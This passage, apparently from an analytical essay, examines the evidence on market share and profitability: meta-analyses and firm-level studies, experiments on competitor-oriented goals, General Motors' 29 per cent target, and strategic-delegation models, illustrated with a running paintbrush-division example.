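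Critics such as Jacobson and Aaker would have predicted that the relationship weakens when studies control for intangible factors, though some of the methods for removing hidden causes also understate a real effect. The weaker results outside PIMS are harder to interpret. PIMS companies may have exaggerated the relationship by defining their own markets, or outside researchers may have obscured it by using broad industry categories.

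In their 1993 meta-analysis, Szymanski and colleagues found a positive average relationship between market share and profitability, but doubted whether it would hold up with better data and models. Later accounts sometimes left out that doubt. A press release from KLU, the Kühne Logistics University in Hamburg, says that PIMS had claimed share to be the most important driver of profit and that the meta-analysis confirmed this.

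### An average elasticity of 0.13

Edeling and Himme (2018), in *When Does Market Share Matter?*, pooled 863 elasticities from 89 studies and found an average of 0.132, so a market share one per cent larger goes with financial performance 0.132 per cent higher. The studies came from six continents and appeared between 1972 and 2017, according to the University of Cologne's press release, *When does market share play a role?*

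In *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability*, a summary for managers, Edeling and Himme report that they accepted only regressions that explained a relative measure of performance, such as ROI, return on sales or stock return. Of the elasticities they collected, 18 per cent were negative and another 45 per cent lay "between 0-100", presumably a misprint for 0 to 0.100. If so, almost two-thirds of the estimates were below 0.1, and a minority of large ones raised the average.

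Pooling studies makes an average more precise but does not remove a bias they share. The 0.132 is a raw average across 89 studies, only some of which tried to correct for hidden causes, so it is neither a clean estimate of market share's effect on profitability nor a pure correlation.

Edeling and Himme also looked for conditions that go with a higher or lower elasticity:

| Comparison | Where the elasticity was higher |
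|---|---|
| Type of product | Manufactured goods, by 0.07 over services |
| Type of customer | Consumers rather than businesses |
| Region | Western Europe and emerging markets rather than the United States |
| Average share in the industry | Medium, rather than very low or very high |
| Market growth | No clear difference |

They suggest that consumers treat popularity as a sign of quality, while business buyers use tenders and purchasing teams. They also suggest that in a mature market like the United States, a firm can gain share only by taking it from rivals. The KLU release adds that price wars there can make a larger share unprofitable. These explanations are plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test them directly. The result for market growth fits poorly with the growth-share matrix, which treats a strong position very differently in fast-growing and slow-growing markets.

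### What 0.13 is worth to a business

If the paintbrush division raises its share from 20 to 22 per cent, a ten per cent increase, an elasticity of 0.132 would raise its ROI by about 1.3 per cent, from 20 to about 20.3 per cent. On $5 million of capital, that is roughly $13,000 a year. At the 1975 slope of half a point of ROI per point of share, ROI would rise to 21 per cent, adding $50,000 a year.

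The gap between the two figures depends on where a business starts. If ROI is 20 per cent to begin with, one more point of share goes with the following gains:

| Starting share | Gain in ROI at an elasticity of 0.132 | Gain in ROI at the 1975 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 0.13 points | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 0.07 points | 0.5 points |

The two estimates almost agree for a business with 5 per cent of its market, but they differ by a factor of about four at 20 per cent, which is near the average share in PIMS. Neither shows whether small businesses gain more or less per point than large ones, because the 1975 slope assumes that each extra point of share goes with the same change in profitability, and a constant elasticity assumes that each 1 per cent increase in share goes with the same percentage change in profitability.

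The KLU release gets the units wrong. It says that profit increases by 0.13 percentage points when share increases by one percentage point. This happens to be correct for the brush division, because its share and ROI are both 20 per cent. For a business with a 5 per cent share and the same ROI, 0.13 points is about a quarter of the right figure. For one with a 40 per cent share and a 10 per cent ROI, it is four times the right figure. The University of Cologne, where Edeling worked, correctly wrote "1 percent" in its own release, *Being the market leader is not everything* (2018).

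### Share compared with customers and brands

Edeling and Himme considered 0.13 low because other research had found average elasticities of 0.72 for customer relationships and 0.33 for brands. If the brush division's measure of its customer relationships rose by ten per cent, an elasticity of 0.72 would raise its ROI from 20 to about 21.4 per cent. Edeling and Himme inferred from the three elasticities that firms should spend 61 per cent of their marketing budget on customer relationships, 28 per cent on brands and 11 per cent on market share.

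These percentages match each elasticity divided by the sum of all three (0.72 ÷ 1.18 is 61 per cent, for example). Splitting a budget this way is reasonable only if a dollar buys the same percentage improvement in each. Suppose the division can raise its share by one per cent for $10,000 but needs $100,000 to raise customer satisfaction by one per cent. Each $10,000 then raises ROI by 0.13 per cent if spent on share and by 0.07 per cent if spent on satisfaction, so share is the better purchase despite its lower elasticity.

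Market share, customer satisfaction and brand strength are also linked, since satisfied customers and a stronger brand usually bring a larger share. The elasticities for customers and brands may contain the same kind of bias, because a well-run firm tends to have both loyal customers and high profits. Edeling and Himme gave more modest advice in a teaching note in the American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom*, recommending that companies question their focus on share and adapt how they use it to their own circumstances.

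### A study of 244 American firms

Bhattacharya and colleagues obtained almost the same elasticity, 0.137, from a single sample. They followed 244 listed American firms in 126 industries from 2000 to 2013, which gave them 3,058 annual observations. These were whole companies rather than business units, with average assets of almost $14 billion and an average market share of just under 7 per cent.

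The study grouped each firm with up to 50 others whose annual reports described the most similar businesses, rather than asking firms to define their own markets. A firm's market could therefore change as its products did. The market totals covered only listed companies, but the effect also appeared when the study used official industry totals that included private firms.

The main regression predicts each firm's net income from its market share the year before. It includes fixed effects and controls for assets, advertising, research spending and market growth. The elasticity of net income with respect to market share has a standard error of 0.038 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.21.

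Bhattacharya and colleagues took the closeness of their 0.137 to Edeling and Himme's 0.132 as a reason for confidence. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Edeling and Himme found lower elasticities in the United States than in Western Europe and emerging markets, so one would expect an American sample to come out below their average. Edeling and Himme also pooled rates of return, while Bhattacharya and colleagues used profit in dollars, although holding assets constant makes the two more comparable. Bhattacharya and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used return on assets instead.

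In dollars, the effect is small. The average firm had $3.9 billion in sales and $839 million in profit. If its market stays the same size, one per cent more share adds about $39 million in sales and, at an elasticity of 0.137, about $1.15 million in profit. The firm would earn 3 cents on each extra dollar of sales, compared with 21 cents on its average dollar. The 3-cent figure may be low partly because fixed-effects estimates tend to be too low when share is measured with error. Taken at face value, though, it leaves the firm little money to spend on gaining the share.

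Losses complicate the estimate because elasticities come from logarithms, and negative numbers have none. For each loss, the analysis therefore uses the logarithm of one plus the size of the loss, with a minus sign in front. If profit is recorded in millions of dollars, a move from a $1 million loss to a $1 million profit then counts about as much as a quadrupling of a large profit. If profit is recorded in single dollars, the same move counts about twenty times as much. The coefficient is therefore close to a true elasticity only for firms with sizeable profits.

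### Did the study isolate the effect of share?

Fixed effects do not remove hidden causes that change over time, so Bhattacharya and colleagues also used a Gaussian copula correction. It adds a term to the regression, calculated from the distribution of the firms' market shares, that is meant to absorb the part of share correlated with those hidden causes. The term was statistically significant, which suggests that such causes were present. But the elasticity rose only from 0.137 to 0.159, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that any remaining bias was modest.

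That conclusion relies on assumptions about how share and the hidden influences vary together. Nobody can check them directly, because the influences are unmeasured. If the assumptions are wrong, the corrected estimate may be biased too, and its agreement with the uncorrected one is weak evidence for the conclusion.

The paper also compares industries where a bankrupt firm had closed with industries where none had, and reports that its main result held. This comparison is closer to an experiment, although a rival's exit can also directly affect the surviving firms' profits.

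Even if the 0.137 estimate were unbiased, it would be an average over whatever mix of advertising, prices, product quality and selling changed these firms' shares. A firm that gains share in some other way has no particular reason to expect the same return.

### Three routes from share to profit

The main aim of the study was to learn why share and profit are related. The authors tested market power, efficiency and the use of popularity as a signal of quality. For each route, they estimated how strongly share predicted a measure of it the following year, and then how strongly that measure predicted later profit. Multiplying the two gives approximately the part of the elasticity that runs through the route:

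| Route | Share to route | Route to profit | Part of the elasticity | Percentage of the explained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | 0.230 | 0.302 | 0.067 | 63% |
| Perceived quality | 0.141 | 0.274 | 0.036 | 34% |
| Efficiency | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.003 | 3% |

The parts add up to 0.106, or 77 per cent of the 0.137. Once the regression included all three measures, the remaining share effect was no longer statistically significant.

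The measure of market power weakens this result because it was calculated from profit. An equation fitted for each industry predicted a firm's profit from its variable costs, with both divided by its assets. The firm's market power was the residual, the difference between actual and predicted profit, so a firm that earned more than its costs would predict counted as powerful.

Many things other than market power can produce such a residual. Suppose two brush makers have the same assets and operating costs, and neither can influence prices, but one earns $100,000 more because it pays less interest on its loans. The variable costs in the equation do not include interest, so that firm appears to have more market power. A tax refund or the profitable sale of a warehouse would have the same effect.

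Since profitable firms often remain profitable, this year's residual should predict next year's profit even if market power didn't exist. The market-power route may therefore reflect little more than share predicting profit and profit predicting later profit. It is unknown how much of the 63 per cent arises this way. A good substitute for the residual may be hard to find. *Pricing Power* (2022), a working paper that Rego co-wrote, suggests that marketing scholars have neglected the subject partly because they lack validated measures of it.

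The evidence on perceived quality is better because it comes from consumers' ratings of brands on an 11-point scale, which are not arithmetically connected to profit. But a firm that releases a better product may gain share this year and higher ratings next year. Its rising share would then predict its ratings even if customers ignored how popular the brand was.

The study measured efficiency by how little a firm spent to achieve its sales. Price also affects this measure, since a firm that charges more for the same product has higher sales for the same expense. The regression also held assets constant, so it did not count savings from size as an effect of market share. The 3 per cent therefore does not mean that large firms have no cost advantage.

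The study also tested predictions about where each route should matter most. It predicted that share would be worth more through market power where customers find it costly to switch supplier, and more through efficiency in young firms, which still have a lot to learn. Both predictions held. It also predicted that service firms would benefit more from the quality signal, because customers can't inspect a service before buying it. Service firms did benefit more from share, but through efficiency, with no significant difference in the quality route. The study suggests that dealing with more customers teaches service firms how to serve them cheaply, but this explanation came after the result was known.

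Edeling and Himme had found the opposite, a higher elasticity for manufacturers than for service firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the disagreement to banks, which made up 92 per cent of the service firms in the earlier sample. In their own data, banks with larger market shares tended to be less efficient, and when they used only banks to represent services, they reproduced the earlier result. An average for services that fits banks may therefore be a poor guide to nearly every other service business.

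### Niche firms and firms that buy share

For niche firms, a larger share went with lower profit. The study identified these firms by counting niche-related words in their annual reports, and included only firms with a single brand. In this version of the model, the basic elasticity was 0.058 and the additional term for niche firms was −0.115, which makes the total negative. The loss came mainly through perceived quality, which is consistent with a loss of exclusivity.

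This result depends on the definition of the market. The study measured something closer to a firm's share of a broad market than to its share of the niche. The result is therefore evidence against expanding beyond the niche, but it doesn't show whether a firm should seek a larger share within it. The study recommends that niche firms either ignore share or measure it only within their niche.

A firm counted as buying share in any year when its average price fell and its share rose. Fewer than 7 per cent of firm-years met this definition, and firms rarely bought share two years in a row. The extra term for these years was −0.036, which reduces the basic elasticity from 0.058 to 0.022. On these coefficients, the benefit of share shrinks by about three-fifths but remains positive, although the paper lists buying share among the conditions in which share lowers profit.

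The test does not settle whether buying share is profitable. It measures whether a given share is worth less in a year of price cuts, not whether the firm would have earned more without them. It also leaves out failed attempts, because a firm that cut its price but gained no share when its rivals cut theirs too does not count as buying share. Yet it includes firms that could charge less because their costs had fallen, like Demsetz's efficient firm, and these may have been right to do so.

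Firms can also gain share without a period of low prices. Fitzgerald and Priolo, in *How Do Firms Build Market Share?*, used scanner data from American shops to follow food brands after they entered a new region. Successful brands gained a good deal of share over their first four years, while their markups stayed flat. This is evidence against the theory that firms attract customers with low markups and raise them later. But data on successful entrants can't show what happened to brands that tried and failed.

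### Revenue share, relative share and unit share

Most of the study uses revenue share, but the authors also compared several ways of measuring share:

| Measure of share | Elasticity of next year's profit |
|---|---|
| Unit share | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Revenue share | 0.151 |
| Revenue share relative to the market leader | 0.222 |
| Revenue share relative to the top three firms | 0.392 |

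They conclude that relative share can predict profit better than a firm's plain share of revenue. Relative share has larger coefficients, but a larger coefficient does not mean a better prediction. The regression with plain revenue share explained 59 per cent of the variation in profit, compared with 52 per cent for the two with relative share.

The study also used the strongest predictor for each of four types of firm to estimate what a one per cent increase in share would be worth to the average firm. The estimates ranged from about $1 million a year for makers of consumer products to almost $6 million for consumer services. Choosing the strongest of several measures after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the effect, especially in small groups, and only 52 firms sold consumer services.

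The difference between revenue share and unit share is more informative, because the only thing that separates them is price:

revenue share = unit share × (the firm's price ÷ the average price in the market)

The brush division's revenue share is 12.5 per cent × ($10 ÷ $6.25), or 20 per cent. If revenue share predicts profit and unit share does not, much of revenue share's predictive power probably comes from price.

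Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that a high price helps customers to see the product as good, while selling many units makes it seem less exclusive. But a firm's price also affects its profit directly. Suppose the division's brushes become fashionable, and it can charge $10.50 without losing customers. Its revenue share rises from 20 to 20.8 per cent, and its profit rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. A researcher would see share and profit rise together, although the division sold no more brushes and the whole gain came from the higher price.

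The study predicted profit a year ahead to try to guard against such a connection. A second version, which replaced each firm's share with its rank and controlled for its sales revenue, gave similar results. Neither step removes the influence of price, since a fashionable brush may still sell for $10.50 the next year, and two firms with equal revenue can charge very different prices. The finding on unit share is therefore a warning to any firm that measures its success in units, because selling a larger share of the market's units did not predict higher profit in these data.

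## What happens to profit when managers are given share as the goal?

The studies of share and profit recorded how large businesses were and how much they earned, but not what their managers were trying to achieve. A business with 30 per cent of its market might have pursued share for a decade, or it might have aimed at profit and grown because customers liked its products, and the two would look the same in a regression. Armstrong and Collopy considered this omission critical and spent nine years collecting evidence on managers' goals for *Competitor Orientation* (1996).

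A goal affects which actions a manager chooses. Suppose the owner of the paintbrush division tells its manager to raise share from 20 to 22 per cent. Cutting the price to $9 would almost reach that target within a year, but would reduce profit by $400,000. A better brush might raise both share and profit, but it would take longer and could fail. A manager whose bonus depends on share has good reason to prefer the price cut, so the average return on share is a poor guide to how a share target will affect profit.

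Many people expect a market share goal to raise profit. In 1992 Armstrong and Collopy asked 102 marketing academics and students what would happen to a firm's long-term profit if share were its primary goal. Of these, 57 per cent expected higher profit and 27 per cent expected lower. Half of 72 managers at seminars in Cleveland, Buenos Aires and Santiago agreed that their firm's primary purpose was to be better than its competitors. This is a competitor-oriented goal, which a firm defines by its position relative to rivals. A share target is the most common goal of this kind.

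### Giving up profit to beat a rival

Between 1986 and 1995, Armstrong and Collopy ran a short pricing exercise with 1,016 people, mostly MBA students with work experience, at two American business schools and one in Argentina. Each subject played the marketing manager of a firm called Big Guys and chose a low or a high price for a new product. The instructions gave the present value of Big Guys' expected five-year profit as $40 million at the low price and $80 million at the high one.

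One group saw only these figures. Two others also saw the expected profit of a rival, Other Guys:

| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Big Guys, all versions | $40m | $80m |
| Other Guys, "harm" version | −$100m | $40m |
| Other Guys, "beat" version | $20m | $160m |

In the harm version, Big Guys earns more than its rival at either price, but the rival loses heavily at the low price. In the beat version, the rival makes money at either price, and Big Guys earns more than the rival only at the low price. In both versions, Big Guys earns $40 million less at the low price, so anyone who cares only about its profit should choose the high one. Six professors of economics and finance reviewed both versions and agreed.

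When the instructions mentioned no rival, 14 per cent of subjects chose the low price. The figure rose to 34 per cent in the harm version and 60 per cent in the beat version.

A low price might still be sensible if it drove the rival out and let Big Guys charge more afterwards. Armstrong and Green (2007) recall in *Competitor-oriented Objectives* that journal reviewers raised this objection, and the experimenters ran further versions to test it. One lengthened the forecast from five years to 20. Another asked subjects to promote one of two managers who had already set prices in comparable regions, one low and one high. The profits were the same as before, and the instructions for the harm version added that every rival had survived. In a third, the company had put both managers' divisions up for sale and received almost identical bids, so the low price had not built up any hidden value.

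| Percentage choosing the less profitable option | No rival mentioned | Harm | Beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a price, 5-year forecast | 14 | 34 | 60 |
| Set a price, 20-year forecast | 12 | 45 | 30 |
| Promote a manager, past 5 years | – | 40 | 51 |
| Promote a manager, past 20 years | – | 25 | 30 |
| Promote a manager, divisions of equal value | – | 52 | 34 |

At least a quarter of subjects chose the less profitable option in every version that included a rival. Hopes of future profit can hardly explain the last row. The size of the effect is much less certain, because some groups were as small as 24 people and the percentages vary widely. Armstrong and Collopy could not explain why the longer forecast halved the figure in the beat version.

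The promotion versions also had no comparison group that saw only the managers' own profits, so we don't know how many people would have promoted the less profitable manager anyway. The instructions called the regions comparable, but some subjects may have taken the rivals' profits as a sign that the more profitable manager's region was richer. They may then have promoted the manager who earned $40 million while his rival earned $20 million because he seemed more skilful than the one who earned $80 million while his rival earned $160 million.

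The subjects' explanations suggest that most were thinking about rivalry. Of the 133 who chose the low price and answered a follow-up question, two-thirds wrote about beating competitors and 38 per cent mentioned profit. One, who had worked for an international consulting firm, wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

Business teaching may encourage this attitude. Among subjects who first read a magazine passage advocating the experience curve as a strategy, 59 per cent chose the less profitable option, compared with 45 per cent of those who had not read it. A neutral description of the curve made no difference in one test and a small difference in another. Subjects who had taken more management courses also chose the low price more often, but this comparison is weak because they had not all seen the same mix of versions.

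The exercise took 10 or 15 minutes, and subjects lost nothing themselves by choosing the low price. No one received a share target. Subjects saw a rival's profit instead, and the instructions fixed the cost of the low price in advance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pursuing share loses money in a real market, but it does show that many people with business training will try to get ahead of a rival even when they know it will lose money.

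Older experiments had found similar behaviour when subjects played for cash. In a 1967 study by Messick and Thorngate, which Armstrong and Collopy describe, two players each chose black or red. Each earned 8 points if both chose black and 5 if both chose red. If they chose differently, the one who chose red earned 2 and the other 1. About a third chose red when they learned only their own earnings. When they also saw the other player's earnings, almost 90 per cent of their last 20 choices were red. Choosing red is the only way to earn more than the other player, but it is also safer, because a player who expects the other to choose red earns 5 by doing the same and only 1 by choosing black. Some players may therefore have chosen red only to protect themselves.

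### Experiments that changed the goal

A more direct test is to give managers different goals. In experiments by Morton Deutsch, published in 1958 and 1960, two people ran imaginary trucking companies that had to share a road. Both companies earned less when the players were told to do better than each other than when they were told to do as well as they could for themselves.

Armstrong and Green describe a later business simulation by Keil and colleagues (2001) with 54 employees of multinational companies. Each employee set the price of one product and believed that classmates were pricing two competing products, but software set those prices. Employees told to maximise profit earned more than those told to do the best they could. The second group chose their own goals and tended to price aggressively to gain share, which suggests that managers with a vague goal may pursue share even when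 nobody tells them to.

Seeing market shares can have a similar effect even when the goal is profit. Abramson and colleagues (2005) had executive MBA students run competing health-plan companies, with part of their course grade depending on total profit. The students set lower prices when they could see their rivals' profits, and lower still when they could also see market shares.

Firms that want only profit also undercut one another, so low prices in such games aren't always a sign of rivalry. Griffith and Rust (1997) ran a game in which three players could each earn $20 if all of them charged $1.50. Players who faced other people earned $7.19 on average and charged close to $1.36, the "envious price" that would put them furthest ahead of the others. But a player with no interest in beating anyone might also have cut his price to take customers from the other two. Deutsch's comparison avoids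 this problem because the game stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

### Twenty large firms

To find out whether goals matter in real companies, Armstrong and Collopy used interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti and his colleagues had held with executives of 20 large American corporations. The interviewers spent about a week at each company between 1948 and 1951, asking how it set its prices, and returned in 1956 and 1957. One of the companies, the supermarket chain A&P, had stated as early as 1937 that its main pricing goal was a larger market share.

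Armstrong and another marketing scholar, Peter Fader, rated each firm's goals from 1 to 11. Firms that aimed only for high profit scored 1, those that aimed only to increase their share scored 11, and firms with both kinds of goal fell in between. Fader worked from a copy of Lanzillotti's article without the figures on profit and share, so a firm's results could not influence his rating. The two men's initial ratings agreed closely.

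They then compared the ratings with each firm's ROI, which in this study means profit after tax as a percentage of total assets. In every period, firms with a stronger share goal tended to earn less:

| Period | Rank correlation between share goal and ROI |
|---|---|
| 1938–46 | −0.54 |
| 1947–55 | −0.43 |
| 1956–64 | −0.37 |
| 1965–73 | −0.43 |
| 1974–82 | −0.45 |

The long period makes it harder to argue that the benefits of share had not yet appeared. Armstrong and Collopy also followed the firms until 1994. All four with only a profit goal survived, while four of the six with only a share goal failed. Armstrong and Green report that a later study extended the figures to 1997 and used other measures of profit, and that all the correlations were again negative.

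With a sample of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of −0.43 runs from about −0.7 to about zero. The five periods provide much less evidence than five separate samples would, because they cover the same firms with the same ratings.

The survival figures are weaker evidence still. If goals made no difference to which four of the ten firms failed, all four would be among the six share-seekers about 7 per cent of the time. One of the four was the oil company Gulf, which Chevron bought in the mid-1980s. Armstrong and Collopy count this as a failure because Gulf was in financial difficulty, although its ROI between 1974 and 1982 was above the sample's median. If we count Gulf as a survivor, the chance that all the failures would be share-seekers rises to 17 per cent.

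Critics of PIMS asked whether a common cause could explain its correlation, and the same question applies here. The profit-seekers included DuPont, Union Carbide and General Electric. The firms with only a share goal sold groceries, meat, cans, tyres, petrol and steel. A firm that sells much the same product as its rivals may earn little and also watch its share closely, whichever goal it adopts. Armstrong and Collopy thought the negative correlation before 1947 counted against the idea that poor results in the 1950s had made firms adopt share as a goal. It does, but we would also expect that correlation if lasting differences between industries affected both goals and returns.

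Comparing firms within the same industry removes most of this problem. The sample contains three industries with firms that had clearly different goals. Their ROI was as follows, with each firm's rating in brackets:

| Firm | 1938–46 | 1947–55 | 1956–64 | 1965–73 | 1974–82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel (6) | 3.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| National Steel (11) | 5.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
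| Kroger (8) | 7.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| A&P (11) | 6.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 4.2 | −2.9 |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey (6) | 5.4 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Standard Oil of Indiana (8) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Gulf (10) | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The pattern disappears if we look only at the years up to 1973. In 12 comparisons between the firms with the strongest and weakest share goals in each industry, the firm with the strongest goal earned more in six, less in five and the same in one. In the last period it earned less in all three industries. Pursuing share may reduce profit only slowly, or this may be chance, since three coin tosses all come up the same way one time in four. The goals were also more than 20 years old by then, and the firms may have changed them.

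General Electric's goals had the lowest possible rating for market share in the 1950s, but in 1981 its chief executive announced that it would be first or second in each of its businesses. Its ROI averaged 7.5 per cent in the decade before the change and 6.0 per cent in the decade after. The company also cut staff and decentralised, as Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge, so the fall is weak evidence that the new goal reduced profitability.

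### Booms, busts and breweries

A share target can be particularly costly when the market fluctuates. Suppose sales of paintbrushes jump from $50 million to $70 million for a year and then fall back. To keep 20 per cent of the market, the brush division has to sell $14 million of brushes instead of $10 million. If 40 cents of each extra dollar is left after the cost of making the brushes, the extra sales bring in $1.6 million. But if the division has to spend $3 million on a factory that stands empty the following year, it loses $1.4 million on the expansion. If the manager kept sales at $10 million, the division's share would fall to 14 per cent during the boom and return to 20 per cent afterwards, and the division would avoid the loss.

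Anterasian and Graham (1989) studied US Federal Trade Commission data on 42 businesses in eight manufacturing industries that went through a boom and a bust between 1974 and 1977. Armstrong and Green report that the businesses that gave up share during the boom earned more in the downturn. Anterasian and Graham also ran a simulation, in which a market share goal led to lower profit than a goal of stable sales when the market was cyclical.

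The field data, unlike the simulation, did not test goals. A business may have lost share in the boom because its factory was already full, which is often a sign of a profitable business. That would make giving up share look wiser than it was. The example also depends on the boom being short, because a factory that stays busy for ten years would pay for itself.

Share can also mislead in a shrinking market. A carmaker or aircraft maker gains share if its sales fall more slowly than the market's, according to an article that Anterasian and Graham co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review. A manager could therefore meet a share target in a year when the company sold less.

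Montgomery and Wernerfelt (1991) studied six large American brewers between 1969 and 1979, when market shares in the industry changed a great deal. They measured success by the return on each brewer's stock, and concluded that gains in market share went with "the destruction, rather than the creation, of firm value" (quoted in Armstrong and Collopy). Unlike the yearly profits in PIMS, stock returns should reflect the later benefits of a larger share as well as the cost of gaining it, provided investors foresee those benefits. If investors expect a larger share to bring higher profits in ten years, the stock should rise now.

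Six firms in one industry are still a small sample, and one brewer that paid too much for growth might have affected the whole result. The study also has no data on the brewers' goals, although some were probably competing for share, given how much shares changed over the decade. The finding does agree with PIMS, in which businesses gaining share earned slightly less than those holding it.

### General Motors and the 29 per cent goal

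General Motors (GM), one of Lanzillotti's 20 firms, aimed first at a high profit in the 1950s and only secondly at maintaining its share. Between 1947 and 1955 it earned the highest ROI of the group. Around 2000 it was losing market share to foreign carmakers and set a goal of 29 per cent of the American market. Employees wore small gold lapel pins with the number 29, according to *It's not always good to create goals* (Cole, 2010). Just Auto (2002) reported that the company treated 29 per cent as a "stretch" goal for 2002, meant to inspire its sales staff, and that officials admitted late that year that they would miss it.

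GM pursued share largely with discounts and cheap loans. Its share rose from 28 to 30 per cent in October 2000, when it offered five years of interest-free credit, worth about $3,000 a vehicle. WardsAuto, a trade magazine, called this a Pyrrhic victory. Susan Docherty, a GM sales executive, later told Cole that the old GM had "a tendency to buy our market share".

General Motors' *2002 Annual Report* contains the results:

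| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US vehicles sold | 27.8% | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| GM vehicles sold in the US | 4.95m | 4.91m | 4.86m |
| All vehicles sold in the US | 17.81m | 17.48m | 17.14m |
| Change in North American net prices | – | −1.3% | −2.1% |
| North American profit, without special items | $4.4bn | $1.5bn | $3.0bn |

GM's share rose by half a point in two years, and the company told its stockholders that this was the first time in 26 years it had gained share two years in a row. But GM sold 94,000 fewer vehicles in the United States in 2002 than in 2000, and its share rose only because the market shrank faster than its sales. GM was also measuring its share of units sold. A company that discounts its cars can gain unit share without gaining revenue share, and in the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, unit share did not predict profit.

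Over the two years, North American profit fell by about a third. GM blamed the 2001 drop on lower prices and lower sales to dealers. In 2002, however, profit doubled while share kept rising and prices kept falling. GM said that higher sales to dealers, a better mix of products and lower costs had more than made up for the price cuts. Whether the goal looks like a failure or a success therefore depends on which year is examined.

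John Smith, who was about to take over GM's North American sales, argued that without incentives its sales would have dropped sharply and profit would have fallen too, Just Auto reported. This is plausible for a carmaker with high fixed costs. If GM has to pay for a factory and its retired workers whether or not it sells another car, even a heavily discounted sale can reduce its loss. But this argument supports discounting only while the extra sales bring in more than they cost, and it doesn't require a target of 29 per cent.

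Three years later, in 2005, GM's North American business made an adjusted loss of $5.6 billion, after a profit of $1.1 billion the year before, according to Just Auto. In IndustryWeek's *GM Lost $8.6 Billion In 2005*, chief executive Rick Wagoner blamed the cost of the company's past obligations and its failure to cut other costs as revenue fell. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* considers that explanation seriously incomplete and puts much of the blame on managers who did not understand their new competitors.

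Lisa Ordóñez, a management professor who has written about the dangers of goals, told Cole that the 29 per cent goal had drawn attention away from profitability, though she did not blame it for all of GM's downfall. A GM spokesman called this a gross oversimplification and said the press had made too much of the pins. The record fits both accounts. GM had a share goal, cut its prices and earned less than before, but nobody knows how much it would have discounted without the goal.

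By 2010, after its bankruptcy, GM had dropped the target, and its executives said their aim was to build better vehicles than anyone else. The marketing professor Byron Sharp similarly argues in *The danger of chasing market share and trying to harm competitors* that growth should result from a strategy to increase profit, though he accepts that a firm may aim for share if it has carefully worked out how the gain will produce profit.

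### When a share goal changes what rivals do

Armstrong and Collopy went further than Sharp and advised firms not to use share as an objective at all. Economists have good reason to doubt such a general rule, because the rival's profit in the pricing exercise depended only on the subject's choice. A rival in a real market makes its own decisions, and those may change if it knows the manager's goal.

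John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by giving the manager a different goal. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. Each decides how much to produce, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If the first firm makes *q* units and its rival makes *r*, the first firm's profit is

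profit = (100 − q − r − 10) × q

which is highest when

q = (90 − r) ÷ 2

The more a firm expects its rival to produce, the less it should produce itself. If both firms pursue profit, each makes 30 units. The price is $40, and each firm earns a profit of $30 per unit, or $900 in total.

Now suppose the first owner rewards the manager for profit plus $22.50 for every unit sold. The manager will act as if each unit cost $22.50 less to make, and will choose

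q = (112.5 − r) ÷ 2

The rival knows about this contract, so it expects the first firm to produce more and cuts its own output. Solving the two equations together gives 45 units for the first firm and 22.5 for the rival, at a price of $32.50. The first firm earns $22.50 on each unit, or $1,012.50 in total, and the rival earns $506.25. The first firm's share has risen from half to two-thirds, and its profit by an eighth.

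Those profits are before the manager's pay. A bonus of $22.50 on each of 45 units would use up the whole profit if the owner paid it in full. But only the weight of sales relative to profit affects the manager's decisions, so the owner could pay a thousandth of the profit and bonus combined, or about $2.

The rival's owner can use the same trick. If each owner chooses the best bonus given what the other does, both settle on $18 a unit:

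| Bonus per unit (first firm, rival) | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 30 and 30 | $40 | $900 each |
| $22.50, none | 45 and 22.5 | $32.50 | $1,012.50 and $506.25 |
| $18, $18 | 36 and 36 | $28 | $648 each |

When both owners pay the bonus, each firm again has half the market but earns 28 per cent less than it did without the bonuses. Neither owner can gain by being the only one to drop the bonus, because an owner who did so while the rival kept paying $18 would earn only $576.

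This makes the field evidence harder to interpret. If firms in some industries have adopted share goals and firms in others haven't, a researcher will find, as Armstrong and Collopy did, that the firms with share goals earn less. That wouldn't show that any one of them should drop its goal. Armstrong and Collopy's findings, Deutsch's trucking experiment and the model all imply that rivals who try to beat one another end up poorer, but the model has different implications for what a single firm should do when its rivals won't change.

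The argument depends on three conditions. First, the rival has to see the contract. If the first owner keeps the $22.50 bonus secret, the rival will still make 30 units, because it expects the manager to maximize profit. The manager will make 41.25 units, the price will fall to $28.75, and the first firm will earn about $773 instead of $900.

The contract also has to be binding, because the rival will not cut its output if it expects the first owner to abandon the contract. Once the rival has cut to 22.5 units, the first owner would earn more, about $1,139, by secretly telling the manager to ignore the bonus and make 33.75 units.

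Finally, the firms have to compete by choosing quantities. Suppose they sell similar but not identical products and compete on price, and that each firm's sales are 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With the same cost of $10 a unit, two profit-seekers both charge $40 and earn $1,800. If one owner offers the manager a bonus of $10 for each unit sold, the manager cuts the price to about $34.70, and the rival cuts its price too, to about $38.70. The first firm's unit share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, but its profit falls to about $1,710. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, an owner earns more by rewarding the manager for limiting sales.

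The bonus in these examples depends on units sold, but companies often set goals for share itself. In 2008, Robert Ritz extended the analysis to managers rewarded for share and found that owners can have a strategic reason to reward share too. The argument is most convincing in industries such as steel, where a firm must choose its capacity years ahead and a rival can see the new mill being built.

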